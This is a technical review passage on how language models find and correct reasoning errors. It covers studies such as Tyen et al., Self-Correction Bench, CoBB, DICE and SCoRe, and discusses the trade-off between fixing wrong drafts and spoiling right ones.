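The table gives the break-even value of s for a corrector that fixes 30% of wrong drafts.

| Right drafts | Highest tolerable share spoiled |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30% |
| 80% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 3.3% |
| 95% | 1.6% |
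| 99% | 0.3% |

### Finding and repairing as separate skills

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested finding errors and correcting them separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions by PaLM 2, a Google model, to simple problems such as sorting words alphabetically. For four of the five tasks, at least three people read each solution and marked the first wrong step, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program marked most of the solutions to the fifth task, which involves matching brackets.

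Five language models then had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, with 52.9% of its answers right, and GPT-3.5 Turbo did worst, with 14.8%. Asking about each step separately helped the models find real mistakes, but they also reported mistakes in more of the faultless solutions. Tyen and colleagues suggest this happens because each extra check is another chance for a false alarm.

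To test repair, Tyen and colleagues told PaLM 2 where the mistake was. The model received its solution up to the step before the mistake, wrote a different next step and continued to the end. As a control, they repeated this from a randomly chosen step.

| Task | Wrong answers fixed, true location | Wrong answers fixed, random location | Right answers spoiled, true location | Right answers spoiled, random location |
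|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting words | 23.5% | 11.8% | 11.1% | 15.6% |
| Tracking objects | 43.9% | 20.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Logical deduction | 36.9% | 21.6% | 11.4% | 13.3% |
| Arithmetic | 18.0% | 10.6% | 0.0% | 8.9% |
| Matching brackets | 18.1% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 15.9% |

Over all five tasks, PaLM 2 fixed about 403 of 1,524 wrong answers when given the true location of the mistake and about 190 when given a random one, so finding the mistake is a bottleneck. But the paper's title somewhat overstates the result, because even with the exact location PaLM 2 left nearly three-quarters of the wrong answers wrong. It also never saw the faulty step while rewriting it, so the test measures how well it retries from the last correct step more than how well it repairs a draft.

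For each of the five tasks, Tyen and colleagues also trained a much smaller version of PaLM 2 to find mistakes in the other four, then tested it on the remaining one. It beat the large, untrained version on four of the five, which is encouraging for small correctors, but its accuracy ranged from 6% to 38%. In simulations on most tasks, the finder had to be right about 60–70% of the time before correction fixed a larger share of the wrong answers than it spoiled of the right ones. When half the drafts are right, correction at that threshold fixes only about as many answers as it spoils.

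#### Newer models

These models date from 2023, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, offers another explanation for some of the failures. He placed the same wrong solution either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own answer, and measured how often the model still reached the right result. His "blind spot" is

1 − (accuracy after its own error) / (accuracy after the user's error).

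A model's blind spot is the percentage by which its recovery rate drops when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that recovers from 60% of the user's errors and 21% of its own has a blind spot of 65%. The average for 14 open models without reasoning training was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models could fix many of the errors they had otherwise left uncorrected. Models trained to reason at length had little or no blind spot.

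A separate corrector should largely avoid this problem, because the draft arrives in its prompt as someone else's text. But finding errors is still hard. In the earlier test, GPT-4 missed almost half the answers even though it was reading PaLM 2's solutions. Tsui also took errors that models had made naturally and failed to correct, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these, perhaps because planted errors are easier to recognise than errors a model is inclined to make.

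### CoBB: representative pairs of right and wrong solutions

*Learning to Correct for QA Reasoning with Black-box LLMs* (Kim, Kim and Yang, 2024) describes CoBB, a method for correcting a closed model's reasoning. The corrector is a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, and the main generator is GPT-3.5 Turbo. Each model writes five solutions to every training question, and solutions that reach the known answer count as correct.

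If six are right and four are wrong, there are 24 possible pairs, of which CoBB keeps four. For every pair, it takes the probability that the untrained corrector gives the right solution and subtracts the probability it gives the wrong one. It then looks for a small set of pairs whose mean μ and standard deviation σ on this measure are close to those of all the pairs, by minimising

(μ − μ_sub)² + (σ − σ_sub)².

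Kim and colleagues call the search a genetic algorithm, but in effect it draws up to 1,000 random sets and keeps the best.

Self-corrective learning favours targets that resemble the draft, whereas CoBB selects pairs that are typical of the whole collection. CoBB can therefore pair a wrong solution with a target that solves the problem in a completely different way. If all ten solutions to a question are right, CoBB uses a solution to another question as the wrong one, which can only teach the corrector to discard the draft.

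CoBB also changes the loss. Right and wrong solutions share much of their wording, and Kim and colleagues found that ordinary training on right solutions made the wrong ones more probable too. They add a term that penalises this:

−log P(right | x) − λ·log σ(log [odds(right | x) / odds(wrong | x)]).

Here x is the question together with a draft, odds(y | x) is P(y | x)/(1 − P(y | x)), λ is 0.1, and σ is now the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

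The penalty mattered much more than the choice of pairs. On ScienceQA, a set of school science questions, accuracy was 74.9% with ordinary training, 86.6% with the penalty, and 88.0% with both the penalty and the selected pairs. Selecting pairs without the penalty gave 73.4%.

#### What the corrector contributes

CoBB raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by an average of 6.2 points over four datasets. On GSM8K, its Mistral corrector raised accuracy from 76.3% to 78.6%, while the same model trained to write correct solutions without drafts reached only 58.0%, so the draft clearly helped. But a corrector of the same size built on Llama 2 lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy on ScienceQA from 81.2% to 76.8%. Model size is therefore only a rough guide to whether a model can correct reasoning, and what it learned in pretraining matters a great deal.

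Kim and colleagues then applied the Mistral corrector to other generators without further training. The table gives accuracy on GSM8K.

| Generator | Drafts | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 43.50% | 56.03% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 49.54% | 61.85% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 76.25% | 78.59% |
| Phi-3 mini | 82.18% | 78.10% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 83.85% | 81.73% |

As the break-even rule predicts, the corrector helped the generators that were right less than about four-fifths of the time and harmed the two that were right more often.

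A right final answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning. In one published example, the question is which of two phrases is a sentence fragment. The corrected answer picks the right option, but its reasoning is about climate and wind direction. The mismatch could be a slip in preparing the example, but a test that checks only final answers would count the correction as a success.

### DICE: an analysis before the answer

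Li, Liao and colleagues (2025) argue in *DICE* that earlier correctors spoil too many right answers because they rewrite a draft without first analysing it. Their corrector reads the question and the draft, writes a step-by-step analysis, and then gives a final answer. The corrector also has to put everything into a strict format such as XML, so the generator, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, can solve the problem in ordinary prose.

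#### Making the analyses

Li and colleagues took 1,000 training questions from each of five datasets and had the generator write five drafts for each. The small model then wrote the analyses itself, in two stages:

1. The untrained small model reads the question and the draft, and writes an analysis and an answer. Li and colleagues keep the result if the answer is right.
2. If the answer is wrong, the small model tries again with the correct answer as a hint. They keep the result if it now reaches that answer and discard it otherwise.

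DICE kept more than 90% of its training examples. Unlike CoBB, it doesn't have to match wrong solutions with right ones. It uses each draft as is, so the corrector also sees correct drafts and learns to reach the same answer. The analyses suit a small model because a small model wrote them, but those from the second stage may be weak. In that stage the model is given the answer as a hint, so it can justify the answer without finding the draft's mistake, and it gets no such hint when it is in use.

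Training starts with ordinary fine-tuning. In the MATH examples, the analysis is about 135 times as long as the final answer, so the answer has little influence on the loss. Li and colleagues therefore add a second phase of reinforcement learning, which gives one point for the right format, one for the right answer and none for the analysis. With a 1.5-billion-parameter corrector, the second phase helped raise accuracy on MATH from 75.6% to 78.8%.

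#### Results by model size

The table gives average accuracy over the five datasets. Li and colleagues trained their own versions of Aligner and CoBB for the comparison.

| Small model | Trained without drafts | Aligner | CoBB | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 40.0% | 65.9% | 81.1% | 85.2% |
| 1.5B | 56.0% | 64.6% | 81.7% | 85.7% |
| 3B | 63.3% | 70.0% | 82.0% | 85.0% |

The 72B model averaged only 58.0% when it had to produce the XML itself after seeing two examples. Comparing DICE with this score overstates its gain, because a badly formatted answer counts as wrong, and on MATH the large model got the format right only 4.8% of the time. The gain over the large model's prose answers is probably much smaller.

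The first two columns of results are more informative about capacity, since both models learned from the datasets' own solutions and only Aligner saw the drafts. Seeing a draft raised the smallest model's score by 25.9 points, the middle one's by 8.6 and the largest one's by 6.7, so drafts helped weaker models more, as they did with LMCor.

DICE did equally well at all three sizes. The 0.5B model solved 12.4% of the MATH problems when trained without drafts and 79.0% as a DICE corrector, so it must have taken most of its answers from the drafts. This is strong evidence that a very small model can put a correct answer into a new format, but much weaker evidence that it can repair a wrong one.

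In another experiment with a similar result, Li and colleagues trained 1.5B correctors on 5,000 MATH examples with different shares of right drafts, then tested each with four generators. The best corrector, trained with half the drafts right, averaged 63.8% accuracy. The one trained only on right drafts averaged 63.1%, a difference of about 15 answers in 2,000, though it had never seen a wrong draft in training. With 25% right drafts, accuracy fell to 60.5%.

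#### How many answers did it spoil?

On every dataset, the 1.5B DICE corrector changed a right answer to a wrong one in fewer than 2% of all test questions. That is fewer than 10 of 500, or fewer than 5 of 229 on StrategyQA, the smallest test set. If 80% of the drafts were right, it made less than 2.5% of those wrong, compared with 35% for Welleck and colleagues' corrector on GSM8K. Fixing a tenth of the wrong drafts would then be enough to offset these errors.

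Aligner and CoBB corrected a fair number of wrong answers but spoiled many more right ones than DICE did. Li and colleagues attribute this to the lack of analysis, but the training targets may explain much of Aligner's poor performance. For MATH, the targets were reference solutions written without seeing the draft, and the 0.5B Aligner scored 48.6%, against 79.0% for DICE. For MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the targets contained only the chosen option and its text, and the scores were 86.8% for Aligner and 88.0% for DICE. Aligner thus almost matched DICE without any analysis when it could simply copy the draft's conclusion.

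The comparison with CoBB is also less direct than it looks, because Li and colleagues did not test CoBB's own way of selecting pairs. They gave their version one right solution per question and used a random solution to another question as the wrong one.

The low rate of spoiled answers may not carry over to other generators. GPT-4.1 mini formatted its answers correctly on 78.6% of the MATH problems and was correct on 67.4%, or about 86% of those it formatted properly. When the same 1.5B corrector handled the formatting, 99.4% of the answers were properly formatted, but only 69.4% were correct. The problems that GPT-4.1 mini formatted properly may have been easier, but if they weren't, the corrector must have spoiled many correct drafts.

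### When training teaches a model to copy

Training can also make a model revise its answers too little. Kumar and colleagues divided the edit distance between a model's two attempts by the attempts' combined length to measure how much the model changed its first attempt. Gemini 1.5 Flash sometimes made large changes before training, but after training on corrections it often made no changes at all.

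The paper's explanation is that two strategies can do equally well on the training problems. A model can learn to improve its first attempt, or it can learn to write the best first attempt it can and leave it unchanged. The second is easier to learn but doesn't teach the model to correct itself. Reinforcement learning had the same problem, since both attempts improved but the gap between them did not grow.

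Their method, SCoRe, avoids this in two stages. It first rewards a better second attempt while keeping the first close to what the original model would have written. It then trains both attempts together and adds a bonus for improvement,

α·(r₂ − r₁),

where r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right attempt and 0 for a wrong one. On MATH, accuracy rose from 60.0% on the first attempt to 64.4% on the second. The model fixed answers to 5.8% of the problems and spoiled 1.4%.

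A separate corrector can't fully adopt the second strategy because it doesn't control the drafts, but copying them can still be its best policy. In the example with 80 right drafts, a corrector that copies everything earns a reward on 80 problems, while one that attempts corrections earns it on only 78. Training would then favour copying, and the corrector might stop attempting repairs before it had learned to make good ones.

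SCoRe's bonus wouldn't solve this. For a given draft, r₁ is fixed, so the reward with the bonus is (1 + α)·r₂ minus a constant. The bonus scales the reward for every success by the same factor, so it doesn't change the balance between fixing wrong drafts and spoiling right ones. A developer would have to change that balance through the mix of drafts, for example by including more wrong ones that the corrector has some chance of fixing.

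When all the drafts are wrong and come from another model, copying a draft never gives a correct answer. In Kumar and colleagues' test on faulty programs written by PaLM 2, SCoRe repaired 60.6%, only 0.8 points more than simple training on pairs.
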